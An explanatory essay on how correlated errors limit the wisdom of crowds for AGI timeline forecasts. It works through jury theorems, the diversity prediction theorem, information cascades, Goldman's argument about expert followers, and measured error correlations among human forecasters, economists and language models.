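Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, assume that the truth affects jurors' votes only through the evidence they share. They define competence as the probability that a juror reads the evidence as an ideal observer would, and they assume that this probability is above one half for any evidence. As the jury grows, its majority converges on the ideal reading. But misleading evidence would mislead even an ideal observer, so the majority's probability of being correct converges only on the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

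They also calculated how far a vote should move an onlooker. Suppose the onlooker starts with even odds on AGI by 2035, each voter has a 0.6 chance of reading the evidence correctly, and the evidence is misleading one time in five, whichever answer is true. If the votes were independent, as in Condorcet's model, a ten-vote lead for yes would bring the odds to (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the onlooker should be 98% confident. With shared evidence, the same lead justifies only 79% confidence, and no lead justifies more than 80%. If the onlooker had started at 30%, the ceiling would be 63%.

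In a very large crowd, a 60% yes vote is enough to establish what the voters' shared evidence suggests, so a unanimous vote would add nothing. An onlooker who wants to be more confident has to find out whether that evidence is reliable.

Dietrich and List contrast this with jurors who each examine the crime scene from a different angle and find a separate piece of evidence. Condorcet's theorem might hold for them if there is always another piece to find. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, even separate tests probably wouldn't be fully independent, because something unusual about a patient's body could spoil every doctor's test for the same virus. The contrast is still useful for timelines, because someone who measures a new aspect of AI progress may raise the limit on what the crowd can know, while someone who only reads the existing reports can at best help the crowd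 reach that limit.

Discussion before a vote gives people more evidence in common, which makes their votes more alike, but the encyclopedia entry argues that it usually makes them more competent too. Discussion can spread a mistake from a popular report, but it also lets a forecaster who has found the mistake warn all the others, and the crowd may then correctly answer a question it would otherwise have got wrong.

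### How much does the correlation tell us?

Other theorists measure the dependence between votes without modeling its causes. Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that Condorcet's conclusions still hold if the average correlation between votes stays below a bound that tightens as the jury grows. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proved that a suitably chosen voting rule still converges on the right answer if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the population grows.

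Whether that condition holds depends on how widely each source is shared. Suppose each forecaster reads one newsletter, each newsletter has 20 readers, and the newsletters' errors are independent. As the crowd grows, so does the number of newsletters, and two forecasters picked at random are less likely to read the same one. The average covariance shrinks towards zero, and Pivato's result applies. If everyone reads the same report instead, two new members covary as much as the original two did, so adding members doesn't reduce the average covariance.

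Even if we know how accurate jurors are and exactly how correlated their votes are, we may not know how often the majority is right. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, considered three jurors who are each right 75% of the time and whose votes correlate at 0.2. The table gives the lowest and highest majority accuracy consistent with these figures, with independent jurors for comparison.

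| | All three right | Two right | One right | None right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 55% | 15% | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Best case | 45% | 45% | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| Independent jurors | 42% | 42% | 14% | 2% | 84% |

When three jurors vote, the majority is wrong whether two of them err or all three do. In the best case, whenever more than one juror is wrong, all three are, so the same number of individual errors produces fewer wrong verdicts. In the worst case, exactly two jurors are often wrong together, and the majority does worse than a single juror.

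Kaniovski proved two theorems that reflect this ambiguity, each with different assumptions about the dependence that remains once the pairwise correlations are fixed. Under one set of assumptions, positive correlation makes the majority less reliable, and adding jurors can make it worse until the jury reaches a certain size. Under the other, correlation has no effect on the majority's reliability. It also has no effect for the three readers of shared evidence in the earlier table, whose majority is right exactly as often as that of three independent voters. Correlation is also a poor guide to the accuracy of large groups. The two invented crowds both have a correlation of one sixth, but as they grow, the majority's accuracy approaches 80% in one and 50% in the other. An analyst deciding how far to trust a majority therefore needs to ask how often the whole group is likely to be misled at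 once.

### A crowd with an opinion leader

Voters can also depend on one another directly. Boland and colleagues modelled a group in which everybody starts with an independent opinion and the same competence *p*. One member is an opinion leader, and each of the others copies the leader's vote with some fixed probability and otherwise votes on their own opinion. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2020) report that a very large group remains infallible if and only if the probability of copying is below 1 − 1/(2*p*).

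Suppose each follower copies the leader with probability *f* and otherwise votes their own opinion, which is right with probability *p*. When the leader is wrong, a follower is right with probability (1 − *f*)*p*. The majority outvotes the leader if this is above one half, which gives the threshold *f* < 1 − 1/(2*p*).

When *p* is 0.6, the threshold is one in six. If followers copy the leader less often than that, enough of them think for themselves that a large crowd is right even when the leader is wrong. Once they copy more often, the crowd is right only when the leader is, so even a very large crowd is no more reliable than the leader alone. The threshold rises with the followers' competence, to 29% if *p* is 0.7 and 44% if *p* is 0.9, but it can never reach 50%.

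This sharp switch appears only in very large groups. In a group of 101 with *p* at 0.6, a copying probability of one in ten is below the threshold, but it reduces the majority's reliability from about 98% to about 90%. When the leader is wrong, each follower has only a 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% chance of voting correctly, and a hundred followers are too few for such a small advantage to reliably produce a correct majority.

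The model is crude, since real forecasters follow several people and often move only partway towards them. But it shows that when individual judgement is weak, a little copying can make the outcome depend on one person, even if five-sixths of the crowd vote on their own opinions.

### From votes to dates

Jury theorems suit questions with two reasonably balanced answers. They suit "Will AGI arrive by 2035?" much better than "Will AGI arrive in 2035?" Any single year looks unlikely in advance, so if 2035 is the true year, most competent people will still vote no. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls this the problem of incredible truths and illustrates it with a panel judging whether the world will warm by exactly 2.3 degrees.

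Voters can also choose among several options, such as decades. List and Robert Goodin showed in 2001 that in a large group, the option with the most votes is almost certain to be right if each voter is more likely to pick the correct option than any particular wrong one. With ten options, a 15% chance of picking the correct one could be enough. But their theorem also requires independent votes, and a misleading report can make a wrong decade the most popular choice.

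The law of large numbers is the counterpart of Condorcet's theorem for an average of dates. If forecasts are independent, come from the same distribution and are correct on average, their mean converges on the true date. The encyclopedia entry describes the last condition as suspicious, and for timelines it rules out the error that a shared report might cause. The diversity prediction theorem looks like a better basis for trusting crowds because it needs none of these conditions.

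### The diversity prediction theorem

The theorem, which the social scientist Scott Page named and popularised, is an equation:

squared error of the average forecast = average squared error of the individual forecasts − variance of the forecasts.

The variance here is the average squared distance between each forecast and the group's mean, and Page calls it diversity. To derive the equation, split each forecaster's error into the distance from the forecast to the group's mean and the distance from that mean to the truth. If *xᵢ* is a forecast, *m* the mean and *T* the true date, then

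*xᵢ* − *T* = (*xᵢ* − *m*) + (*m* − *T*).

Now square both sides and average over the forecasters. The cross term is 2(*m* − *T*) times the average of (*xᵢ* − *m*), and that average is zero because deviations from a mean always cancel. What remains is

average of (*xᵢ* − *T*)² = average of (*xᵢ* − *m*)² + (*m* − *T*)²,

which is the theorem with its terms rearranged.

Suppose that four people forecast AGI in 2030, 2034, 2040 and 2056, and that it arrives in 2032. Their mean forecast is 2040.

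| Forecast | Error (years) | Squared error | Distance from the mean (years) | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | −2 | 4 | −10 | 100 |
| 2034 | +2 | 4 | −6 | 36 |
| 2040 | +8 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| 2056 | +24 | 576 | +16 | 256 |
| Average | +8 | 162 | 0 | 98 |

The mean is eight years too late, so its squared error is 64, which is 162 − 98.

Because variance is never negative, the squared error of the mean can never exceed the average squared error of the forecasters. This holds for any set of forecasts, even if all four people copied the same report. The guarantee is modest, because the mean doesn't have to beat the best forecaster, or even most of them. Here two of the four forecasters were only two years off, while the mean was off by eight.

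The guarantee also doesn't limit how wrong the crowd can be. If a shared report had moved all four forecasts eight years later, the diversity would still be 98. The average individual squared error would rise to 354, the squared error of the mean would be 354 − 98 = 256, and the mean would be 16 years too late. Before AGI arrives, an analyst can calculate only the diversity, because the other two numbers depend on the true date.

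### Why more diversity doesn't always help

Making forecasts more diverse can make their mean less accurate. The equation subtracts diversity from the average individual squared error, but changing the forecasts to increase diversity usually changes that average too. Suppose the last forecaster says 2072 instead of 2056. Diversity rises from 98 to 274, but the average individual squared error rises from 162 to 418, so the mean is 12 years too late instead of eight. If that forecaster had said 2040, diversity would have fallen to 18 and the mean would have been only four years late.

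More diversity reduces the crowd's error only if it raises the variance of the forecasts by more than it raises their average squared error. A new forecast can do this if it falls on the other side of the truth from the current mean, but one on the same side and further out than the mean makes the mean less accurate. Since nobody knows the true date in advance, nobody can tell from the forecasts alone which kind a new one will be.

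The equation describes one set of forecasts and one outcome. To see where dependence comes in, one has to average over the errors that the forecasters might have made. Let *B* be the forecasters' average bias, meaning the average of their expected errors. Let *V* be the average variance of their errors, and *C* the average covariance between the errors of two different forecasters. The expected squared error of the mean of *n* forecasts is then

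*B*² + *V*/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*C*.

Statisticians call this the bias-variance-covariance decomposition. A larger crowd shrinks the variance term and leaves the bias term unchanged, while the weight on the covariance grows towards one. If every forecaster has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, then *C* is ρσ², and the last two terms add up to the variance of an average given in the previous section.

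The decomposition also shows which kind of diversity is useful. If the forecasters all have the same bias, the expected diversity of their forecasts is (1 − 1/*n*)(*V* − *C*). Diversity can therefore increase because individual errors become larger, which raises *V*, or because forecasters share less error, which lowers *C*. The table compares these two changes for four unbiased forecasters, starting from the previous section's invented crowd, in which the common error was typically five years and the individual errors ten.

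| | Expected individual squared error | Expected diversity | Expected squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | 125 | 75 | 50 |
| Individual error variance doubled | 225 | 150 | 75 |
| Same accuracy, no shared error | 125 | 94 | 31 |

Doubling the individual error variance doubles the diversity and makes the crowd less accurate. Replacing the shared error with individual error of the same size increases diversity by only a quarter, but it cuts the expected squared error of the mean by more than a third. Someone who chose the group with the widest spread of forecasts would therefore choose the least accurate one.

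### Medians and "never"

The diversity prediction theorem doesn't apply to medians. Its cross term vanishes because deviations from the mean add up to zero, and deviations from the median generally don't. The median of the four forecasts above is 2037, which is five years late and closer to the truth than the mean. But a median can do worse than its forecasters on average. If three people say 2050, two say 2032 and the truth is 2032, the median's squared error is 324, while the average individual squared error is about 194.

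The median has a different guarantee, which is that at least half of the forecasters will miss the true date by at least as much as it does. If the median is too late, for example, at least half of the group gave that date or a later one, so their errors are at least as large. This guarantee doesn't require independence either, and it also doesn't limit the size of the median's error.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a jury theorem for medians, which Morreau proved in 2021. Voters place something on an ordered scale of grades, and their median grade becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, provided two conditions hold. The votes must be independent given the true grade, and the chances of grading too high and too low must differ by less than the chance of being exactly right. If the grades are years and each forecaster has a 5% chance of naming the right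 one, then a 49% chance of being too late and a 46% chance of being too early would meet the second condition, but 55% and 40% would not. Coarser grades, such as decades, make this condition easier to meet because people are more often exactly right. But a report that leads most of its readers to forecast too early a date can violate it on either scale.

Medians become essential when some forecasters answer "never". If the person who said 2056 had said 2156, the mean would have moved from 2040 to 2065, and the median would have stayed at 2037. If that person had said "never", the mean would not be a finite date. The average individual squared error and the diversity would both be infinite, so their difference would be undefined. The median would still be 2037, because it depends only on the order of the answers, and "never" comes after every date. The median fails to give a date only when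 half or more of the group says "never".

The same problem can arise within one person's forecast. Someone who gives AGI a 1% chance of never arriving has no finite expected date, even if the other 99% lies before 2040. Dropping the "never" answers, or the "never" part of each distribution, makes the mean finite but too early as a summary of what people believe.

A better solution is to average probabilities instead of dates. Suppose that four people give AGI by 2035 probabilities of 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%, and that it does arrive by then. If the outcome is scored as 1, the average probability of 0.4 has a squared error of 0.36. This equals the average individual squared error, 0.41, minus the variance of the forecasts, 0.05, so the diversity prediction theorem holds again. An analyst can repeat the calculation for every year, which averages whole probability curves, as Grace and colleagues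 did with their survey responses. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance to "never" causes no difficulty, because their curve levels off at 80%.

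## Does a forecaster who relies on someone else's estimate add evidence?

Many people adopt a forecast from somebody they trust. In the opinion-leader model from the previous section, enough copying can make a very large crowd no more reliable than its leader. That model assumes all reliance is copying, but a person who relies on a leader may first have checked the leader's reasoning or track record.

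### A guru and his followers

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether a novice should side with the larger group when experts disagree. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, because they hold the same opinions. If every reliable person's opinion deserved some weight, the guru could make his views more credible by recruiting followers. Goldman argues that a novice who knows how the followers form their beliefs should count the group as one opinion.

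His argument uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of some evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the old odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds. If a leader X and a follower Y both endorse a claim H, the ratio is

Suppose forecaster X endorses a hypothesis H about AI timelines, and forecaster Y, who relies on X's estimate, agrees. Together, the two endorsements multiply the odds of H by [P(X endorses H, if H is true) / P(X endorses H, if H is false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)], where the probabilities in the second ratio assume that X has endorsed H. If Y is equally likely to agree whether H is true or false, the second ratio is 1 and Y adds no evidence. Y does add evidence for H if Y is more likely to agree when H is true, for example because Y checks X's reasoning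 and can catch some of its errors.

The first factor is the value of X's opinion alone, and the second is what Y adds. A blind follower always agrees with X, so the second factor is 1/1 and Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing if Y agrees with X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as that percentage is the same whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector".

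Y adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. Y might work independently of X, for example by running a separate experiment. Or Y might listen to X's reasons, think of objections that X had missed, and find that they don't undermine those reasons. In the second case Y's belief still depends on X, but Y could have caught a mistake.

The table shows how much difference this makes if X is right 70% of the time and the novice starts with even odds.

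| Second person | Agrees when X is right | Agrees when X is wrong | Combined likelihood ratio | Novice's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | – | 2.33 | 70% |
| Pure copier | 100% | 100% | 2.33 | 70% |
| Checker | 90% | 60% | 3.5 | 78% |
| Independent source, as good as X | 70% | 30% | 5.44 | 84% |
| Strict checker | 30% | 5% | 14 | 93% |

The strength of a checker's agreement as evidence depends on how much more often they approve true claims than false ones. The ordinary checker lets most mistakes through, so their agreement is weaker evidence than an independent opinion. The strict checker's agreement is stronger evidence than an independent opinion, even though this person only considers claims X has already made.

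A checker's agreement is informative only because they might have refused. If the ordinary checker refuses to endorse X's claim, the ratio falls to 2.33 × 0.1/0.4, or 0.58, and the novice should think the claim is probably false. A novice who hears only from checkers who agreed will overestimate the support for a claim.

### Followers who choose their leader well

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt explain in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas* that Goldman holds the probabilities fixed. But these probabilities represent what it is rational for the novice to believe, and learning that somebody follows an expert can change the novice's opinion of that expert. If sensible people who know a weather forecaster's record rely on her, their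 reliance is a reason to trust her, since they may be good judges of forecasters even if they forecast poorly themselves.

Suppose the novice thinks X is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled, and that a skilled forecaster is right 90% of the time and an unskilled one 50%. X's opinion alone is then right 70% of the time, as before. Suppose also that a follower who knows X's record, but never looks at the claim, would follow X 80% of the time if X is skilled and 20% of the time if X is unskilled. Once the novice learns that this person follows X, the chance that X is skilled rises from 50% to 80%. X's claim is then 82% likely to be true, and the likelihood ratio rises from 2.33 to 4.56.

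A second follower who judged X separately would raise the ratio to 7.1. But no number of followers could raise it above 9, the ratio for a leader whom the novice knows to be skilled, because these followers give evidence only about X's skill.

The example also satisfies Goldman's own condition. X is more likely to be skilled when X is right, so a good judge of leaders will agree with X more often when X is right, even without examining the claim. The two philosophers disagree more about which followers count as non-discriminating than about the mathematics.

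Alexandra (2014), reviewing the book *What to Believe Now*, finds its reply to Goldman persuasive. Even if most climate scientists took their view of human-caused warming from a few colleagues, they are well placed to know which colleagues to trust, so a layperson can reasonably side with the majority. But Alexandra rejects the book's further claim that a rumour generally becomes more credible as it spreads because people filter out implausible ones. A group with false beliefs will find rumours plausible when they fit those beliefs. Followers are a good filter only under conditions like those in workplaces, where rumours do tend to be accurate. There, the hearers have a stake in the truth, several people hold relevant information, and everyone knows who is unreliable.

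### Could anyone have predicted the agreement?

Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that a belief based entirely on someone else's can still add support. She distinguishes followers who assess their source and watch for signs of error from those who just parrot it. In her view, parroted opinions are worthless because parroting is irrational, so philosophers don't need a special principle about dependence to explain their worthlessness.

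Barnett's *Belief Dependence* answers the question with an example about telling the sex of chickens. One person uses a method based on the chicken's head movements, and millions of others use a method based on its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. The one person says that a chicken is female, and the millions say that it is male. All of them are rational and none has influenced another, but the chicken is equally likely to be female or male, because the millions all applied the same method to the same chicken.

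Barnett proposes that a second opinion depends completely on a first if someone who knew how both people form their opinions could be certain in advance that the second would follow from the first. A student who double-checks a classmate's answers but never changes any adds no evidence by agreeing. If the student catches half of the classmate's mistakes and never rejects a correct answer, agreement doubles the likelihood ratio.

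By the same test, a follower who chooses a leader carefully adds only a judgement that the leader is reliable. The student's agreement with the classmate shows that the student made this judgement. If we already know that, the agreement adds nothing, and the judgement would have counted just as much if the student had missed the exam.

An opinion can add no evidence even when nobody could predict it with certainty. Barnett imagines a student who rolls a die, copies a reliable classmate's answer on one to five, and writes the opposite answer on a six. The student is usually right, but whether they disagree with the classmate depends only on the die. A forecaster who moves a published date by a year or two for no good reason is doing much the same thing, though the resulting spread of dates may look like independent judgement.

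Accuracy doesn't guarantee new evidence either. In another of Barnett's cases, a student asks three friends who work separately and adopts the majority answer. She may be more accurate than any of them, but anyone who has seen their answers learns nothing from hers.

### How a cascade starts

Rational people can become copiers without intending to. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how in their 1992 model of information cascades. People answer the same yes-or-no question in turn, and each hears the earlier answers but not the reasons for them. Suppose that the odds start even, that each person's private evidence points the right way 70% of the time, and that anyone left with even odds goes by their own evidence. (In the original model they toss a coin, which changes the numbers but still produces cascades.)

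The first person's evidence points to yes, so she says yes. Everyone can infer what her evidence was.

The second person's evidence also points to yes, so he says yes. If it had pointed to no, it would have cancelled hers, and he would have said no. His answer therefore also reveals his evidence, and the odds are now 5.44 to 1 in favour of yes.

The third person's evidence points to no, which divides the odds by 2.33 and leaves them at 2.33 to 1 in favour of yes. Yes is therefore 70% likely given everything she knows, so it is reasonable for her to say yes against her own evidence.

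The fourth person realises that the third would have said yes whatever her evidence was, so he learns nothing from her answer and faces the same choice she did. Everyone after him is in the same position. A thousand yes answers therefore contain only the evidence of the first two people.

If the first two people disagree, their evidence cancels and the process starts again with the third. In any such pair, both people are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time, so the cascade settles on the wrong answer in 9 cases out of 58, or about 16%. A larger crowd doesn't reduce that figure. If 101 people with separate evidence of the same quality answered without hearing one another, the majority would almost never be wrong.

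A cascade is also easy to overturn. If a late arrival has evidence that is right 90% of the time and it points to no, its likelihood ratio of 9 outweighs the 5.44 from everybody else. An onlooker who knows this should side with that one person, even against a thousand others. Goldman points out more generally that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent. Coady uses the research on cascades to show what is true in Goldman's principle, but he still gives a qualified defence of relying on how many people agree.

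Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in a laboratory in 1997. One urn held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and another held two marked *b* and one marked *a*. The experimenters chose an urn at random. Students in groups of six then took turns drawing a ball, looking at it privately, putting it back, and announcing which urn they thought it came from. They earned money only for correct answers. Cascades formed in roughly seven in ten of the rounds in which the early draws made one possible, and some settled on the wrong urn.

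In the other rounds, at least one student followed their own draw even though the earlier announcements outweighed it. Those students lowered their own chance of being right, but they gave the people after them information that a cascade would have hidden.

Cascades form easily when people can only say yes or no. If the third person gave a probability instead, she would say 70% if her evidence pointed to no and 93% if it pointed to yes, so the next person could tell which evidence she had. Forecasters who publish probabilities can therefore avoid a cascade in principle, but only if they work out their own figures instead of adopting the one in circulation.

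### When dependent reports are worth more

Dependence can strengthen evidence. Barnett describes two people with complementary skills, who rarely make mistakes on the same questions. Suppose that each is right 70% of the time, and that they are both right 45% of the time and both wrong 5% of the time. When they agree, the odds are 9 to 1 that they are right, compared with 5.44 to 1 if their errors were independent. Such negatively correlated errors are uncommon among people who share their sources.

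Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found a different exception in 2003, which *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) discusses. If nobody knows whether the measuring devices work, two positive results from one device can be stronger evidence than one from each of two devices. For example, suppose a device has a 10% chance of working. A working device is always right, while each reading from a broken one has a 10% chance of being positive, whatever the truth.

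One positive reading from each of two such devices has a likelihood ratio of about 4.5. Two positive readings from a single device have a ratio of about 12, because a broken device would produce two in a row only one time in a hundred, so the second reading is good evidence that the device works. This holds only if a broken device gives a fresh random reading each time. If it got stuck on its first reading, the second would add nothing. A forecaster who repeats last year's date may be like the stuck device.

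### When the message passes through other people

Pilditch and colleagues also consider two friends, Alex and Jessie, who both say there will be a storm. Weather reports are right 80% of the time, and the friends sometimes garble them. Hearing Alex raises the listener's confidence from 50% to 68%. Jessie's agreement raises it to 82% if the friends relied on separate weather reports, but only to 76% if they relied on the same one.

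Jessie adds some evidence even in the second case, because Alex might have relayed the weather report incorrectly. But hearing from more friends who had seen the same report could never raise the listener's confidence above 80%, and a listener who had already read it would learn nothing from them.

These figures come from a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables influence which. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its inputs. Pilditch and colleagues then add Danny, who listens to both friends and tells the listener only his own conclusion. In their example, Danny's table has him say "storm" 70% of the time if both friends do, 50% if one does and 30% if neither does. With these probabilities, his report is equally strong evidence whether or not the friends used the same weather report.

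That result depends partly on the numbers. Each friend who says "storm" adds the same 20 percentage points to the chance that Danny will say it, so how often the friends agree makes no difference. If Danny said "storm" only when both friends did, his report would carry more weight in the network when their sources were separate.

The deeper objection still stands. Danny's table describes how he does respond, and an analyst can't use the network to work out how he ought to respond to friends who may have shared a source. To correct for his double counting, the analyst has to know how he does it and enter that by hand. People in a real social network also talk back and forth, which the standard diagrams don't allow because their arrows can't form loops, and nobody knows the full list of who has spoken to whom. Simulations of such networks often avoid the problem by treating every source as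 independent, so the simulated people count the same evidence twice and become too confident.

### What to find out before discounting a forecast

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that experts' opinions may count as independent until there is evidence that they are not. That default is hard to defend when forecasters cite the same report as the reason for their estimates.

Suppose a forecaster says AGI will arrive in 2032 and credits a report with that date. If the report isn't already in the aggregate, her forecast is a useful second-hand account of it. Otherwise, the forecast's value depends on what she would have said if the report had been wrong. If she would have accepted 2045 just as readily, she adds no evidence, however eminent she is.

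If the forecaster chose this report over others because she knew its author's record, her choice is evidence about the author, and is most useful to an analyst who doesn't know that record. If she checked the report's assumptions, her agreement is stronger evidence the better she is at finding errors. She can demonstrate that skill by naming similar reports she has rejected. The analyst also needs to know which assumptions she checked, because ten readers who all tested the report's chip prices and trusted its other assumptions add little more evidence than one.

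## How strongly do forecasters' errors correlate on questions that have been resolved?

Nobody can score AGI forecasts yet, but researchers have measured shared error on many questions with known answers, including the number of sweets in a jar, inflation a year ahead, and recent AI benchmark scores.

### When people see each other's answers

A researcher named King asked 82 visitors to a university open day how many sweets were in a jar. There were 752, and the median guess was 751. King also tested groups who had heard the previous guess, a random earlier guess or the average of all guesses so far. Their medians ranged from 882 to 1,109, which is 17% to 47% too high, according to National Geographic's *Knowledgeable individuals protect the wisdom of crowds*. Hearing other guesses gave these groups a common error that the first group didn't have.

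*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports a more controlled experiment with 144 people. Participants answered factual questions and could then revise their answers over several rounds. Some saw the average of other people's answers, some saw all the answers, and a control group saw none. Seeing other answers narrowed the spread without making the crowd's combined answer more accurate. It also left the truth nearer the edge of the range of answers and made people more confident.

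The diversity prediction theorem implies that if the spread of estimates shrinks and the crowd's error stays the same, the average individual must have become more accurate. Social influence in this experiment therefore helped individuals without helping the crowd, because it reduced the individual errors that averaging would have removed anyway and left the common error in place.

A reply, *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014), disputes the claim that groups gain nothing from such feedback. It calls the result surprising given earlier research on the Delphi method, in which experts answer private questionnaires over several rounds and receive feedback between them. Rowe, Wright and McColl had found in 2005 that both statistical feedback and arguments improved accuracy. Arguments can expose mistakes that a bare average can't, but this difference doesn't fully explain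 the disagreement because statistics helped too.

A much larger experiment suggests that the effect of social influence depends on the question. *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* collected more than 500,000 responses from nearly 2,000 people. In some instances, social influence led to herding and made the crowd less accurate.

Researchers worked with Estimize, a website where users regularly predict company earnings, to randomize what users could see before they answered. The data covered 2,516 users and 2,147 earnings announcements. According to Olin Business School's *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019), Estimize said on its blog that the forecasts users made without seeing anyone else's were "unequivocally better". AGI forecasters rarely answer without seeing other forecasts, since anyone can look up the Metaculus median.

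### Experts who answer separately

Experts' errors can be correlated even when they never see each other's answers. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, examined 28 expert panels from studies by Delft University of Technology. Each panel answered some test questions whose true answers the researchers knew. Kallen and Cooke recorded whether each expert's median estimate was above or below the truth, then correlated these records between experts.

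In a panel of eight experts on atmospheric dispersion (how released material spreads through the air), the experts' errors had an average correlation of 0.55. All eight experts guessed too low on 8 of the 23 test questions. If each expert had guessed too low just as often, but independently of the others, this would probably have happened on at most one question. Errors were less correlated among five investment managers who estimated office rents, with an average correlation of 0.32.

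These figures probably understate the correlation between the errors themselves, because a record of "above" or "below" ignores the size of each error. If errors follow a bell curve centred on the truth, 0.55 on this measure corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.76, and 0.32 to about 0.48. The measure also compares each expert with their own average, so it leaves out any tendency to err in one direction that the whole panel shares. All eight dispersion experts, for example, were below the truth more often than above it.

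Kallen and Cooke could reject the hypothesis of independence in only about half of their panels, and they remarked that many people would have expected stronger evidence of dependence. They also noticed that the test tended to detect dependence in panels with more test questions. It rejected independence in 11 of the 12 panels with more than 14 test questions, but in only one of the 14 panels with 14 or fewer. (The other two panels have no test result.) The panels that seemed independent may just have answered too few questions for the dependence to show.

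Economists have a longer record of resolved forecasts. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, studied the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2023. They drew random groups of different sizes and compared the squared error of each group's average forecast with that of a single forecaster. The correlation between forecasters' errors was 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth, depending on how many quarters ahead they were forecasting, and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation.

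With correlations that high, averaging the forecasts of any number of these economists is equivalent to averaging at most about 1.25 independent forecasts of growth, or 1.7 of inflation. For growth one quarter ahead, averaging five forecasts cut the squared error by 16%, and averaging 15 cut it by 18%. Diebold and colleagues suggest that growth forecasts resemble one another because simple models of growth are hard to beat, while inflation is more complicated, so economists use a wider variety of models.

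### Language models and the people they learned from

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* measured the same kind of correlation between AI systems. Its author asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, and calculated each error as the probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across the three pairs, with a mean of 0.77. The paper equates this with an effective number of about 1.3, but the usual formula gives 1.18. Some models may have seen the outcomes in their training data, but leaving out the 154 questions that all three had answered correctly and with near certainty only raised the mean to 0.78.

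*The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for the error correlation between human forecasters, citing a 2014 paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick. Their earlier manuscript, *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012), suggests a higher figure. They collected 40 experimental datasets in which nearly 1,400 people had privately estimated quantities such as distances, prices and weights. For each question, they divided the error of the crowd's average by the average error of its members. The crowd did 37% better than its average member, but only 21% better when the members were professional economists forecasting six indicators.

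If common and individual errors are both normally distributed, the 37% improvement implies a ρ of roughly 0.5, and the 21% improvement implies roughly 0.8. A ρ of 0.2 would have produced an improvement of more than 50%. The economists' forecasts come from the same survey that Diebold and colleagues used, so they don't independently confirm its high correlations. But the experimental participants answered privately, and about half of their squared error still seems to have been shared. Human forecasters' errors may well be less correlated than language models' errors, but the gap is probably smaller than the paper suggests.

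*The Oracle's Fingerprint* also tested whether the models' errors had spread to Metaculus users. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, it compared the community's forecast shortly before the launch with its forecast about three months later. The community tended to move towards the models' answers, but it also moved towards the truth, as expected when news arrives. After adjusting for the movement towards the truth, the community moved about 2% of the way towards the models' forecasts, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% away from them to 7% towards them.

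This is weak evidence that people were unaffected. If the true effect were as large as the estimate, the test would have had only about a 23% chance of detecting it. The models also dated from around 2025, so nobody could have consulted them in early 2023, and few people had been using such systems for long by then.

Human and model errors could correlate even if people hadn't copied the models. Before ChatGPT launched, Metaculus users overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 25 percentage points on 16 technology questions, which matches the models' average overestimate on technology questions. Across five subject areas, human errors from before the launch correlated at 0.87 with model errors. Five areas are too few to establish much, but the similarity would make sense if the models had learned from the same books, articles and news reports as the people.

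### The outcome's own randomness

Subtracting the outcome from a probability produces errors that correlate even when forecasters' mistakes are independent. Suppose two people forecast many events that each have a 50% chance of happening. Both know this, but the probabilities they write down typically vary around 50% by 10 percentage points, for unrelated reasons. Both errors are close to −0.5 when an event happens and close to +0.5 when it doesn't, so they correlate at 0.96.

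To separate the two, let *q* be the probability that the best available evidence supports, *pᵢ* a forecast and *o* the outcome. Then

*pᵢ* − *o* = (*pᵢ* − *q*) + (*q* − *o*).

The difference between *pᵢ* and *q* is the forecaster's mistake. The difference between *q* and *o* is the outcome's own randomness, which is the same for everyone. Let *M* be the variance of one forecaster's mistakes, *K* the covariance between two forecasters' mistakes, and *R* the variance of *q* − *o*. If nobody has evidence beyond what *q* reflects, the measured correlation is

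(*K* + *R*) / (*M* + *R*).

In the example, *K* is 0, *M* is 0.01 and *R* is 0.25. The correlation of interest is *K*/*M*, which is zero.

The results for language models allow a rough correction. The Metaculus community's forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.084 on the same 568 questions. That figure includes the community's mistakes as well as the randomness, so *R* was probably no higher than 0.084. The models' errors had an average variance of about 0.163 and a correlation of 0.77, so their covariance was about 0.125. Subtracting 0.084 from both the variance and the covariance leaves 0.079 and 0.041, which gives a correlation of about 0.5. The models' mistakes therefore had a correlation between 0.5 and 0.77, though any outcomes they had seen in training would make this calculation less reliable.

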